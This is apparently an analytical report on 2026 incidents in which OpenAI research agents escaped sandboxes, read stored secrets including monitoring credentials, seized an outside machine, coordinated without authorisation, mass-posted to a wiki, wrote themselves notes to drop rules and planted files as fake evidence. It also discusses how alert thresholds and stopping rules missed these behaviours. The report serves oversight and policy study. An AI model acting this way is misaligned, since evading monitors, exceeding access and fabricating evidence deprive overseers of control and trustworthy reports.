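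Some cases with better endings do become public. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that on 20 July OpenAI described another unreleased model, which had left its sandbox and posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. *OpenAI Pauses Advanced AI Model After Repeated Security Evasions* says the company paused access to this model while rebuilding its defences. The article also cites a study, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that reports of AI misleading its users or getting around safeguards grew fivefold from late 2025 to early 2026. Reports can rise because more people are using and watching AI systems, so the true increase may be smaller.

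Other cases may stay hidden because they ended badly or because nobody noticed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, notes that the known escapes mostly involved models trying to tell people they had finished a task. A model that escaped for some other reason might not tell anyone. Warnings look more reliable than they are when harmless alerts are missing from the record, and missing escapes make danger look rarer than it is. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

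### Rules for stopping a run

AI companies had written rules for stopping before 2026, but most of these rules depended on a model's capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes commitments to stop deploying a model if it gains a dangerous capability before the right safeguards are ready. The staff on 27 June instead had to judge a model's behavior.

The groups with authority were also far removed from the alerts. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison from 2025, lists OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reports to the company's leadership and a board committee, and several councils at Google DeepMind that approve response plans when a model reaches an alert threshold. Such groups can decide whether a model is fit for release, but they are too slow to handle an alert in the middle of a test. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator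 Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* found no public control plan from either Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenAI's framework did require safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of models with high cyber capabilities, but it is not obvious that this requirement covered a test.

After the incident, OpenAI set rules for its monitoring alerts. The monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment themselves. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also building tools that would end a test automatically if nobody answers.

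The new rule mainly changes what happens when staff are unsure. In June a run continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it, but now a severe alert stops the run unless somebody can show that the alert is false. Gruetzemacher recommends similar automatic "circuit-breakers", which people can reset quickly, for accidental loss of control, but prefers measures that people escalate deliberately for an adversary that adapts. OpenAI's agents had features of both kinds of case, since nobody intended them to coordinate, but they looked for new routes whenever staff closed an old one.

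The rule could have saved about four and a half hours on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. By 14:43 agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and about an hour later they took control of a machine outside their sandbox. If OpenAI had taken the full half hour to notify staff and another half hour to decide, it would have begun stopping the runs at about 13:03, before either event. Stopping them all might have taken longer, because OpenAI did not fully block new runs of the test until the next day.

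It is less certain that the rule would have stopped the run on 27 June. The alert was real, so staff could not have dismissed it as false. But the half-hour limit applies only to the most severe alerts, and somebody might have rated probing inside a research network as less severe. OpenAI is therefore developing a scale defining which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level requires. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, which would cover much of what staff saw in May and June.

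A scale like this can still miss a danger that grows gradually. During training, the number of unauthorised messages hardly changed while their content became more serious, so a trigger based on the number alone would not have gone off. A trigger applied to each alert separately can also fail, because three moderate alerts in three different teams may never reach the level that requires action. OpenAI plans to name the teams that must take part in each response, which should help if those teams also see one another's earlier alerts.

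OpenAI also promises to make clear who may pause a run, isolate a system, warn outsiders and approve a restart. Restart approval matters most for what went wrong on 7 July, but whoever gives it also needs to know what evidence to ask for. A sensible minimum would be an explanation of why the agents misbehaved and a test of whether they still do.

OpenAI did something like this with the model that had posted on GitHub. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and staff judged the ones it missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. That may well have been harmless, but the staff who let the probing on 27 June continue apparently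 thought that was harmless too. Whether such actions are minor depends partly on whether they are becoming more frequent or more ambitious.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made the episode public, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. By the end of the month it had disclosed six more episodes. *AI Guardrails Are the New Black* (Hunter, 2026) describes two of them, in which one research model wrote itself a note to stop following the rules and another put files on the internet to cite later as evidence.

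Reports like these make the public sample more balanced, but the company still chooses what goes into them. State officials may obtain more information. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and that other states asked it to preserve documents. Independent audits could reveal even more. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that OpenAI and five other companies agreed to such audits and to "robust internal controls" in September 2026, though the pact leaves the industry to regulate itself. An auditor who could read a company's full record of alerts, including those staff dismissed, could count how many were harmless.
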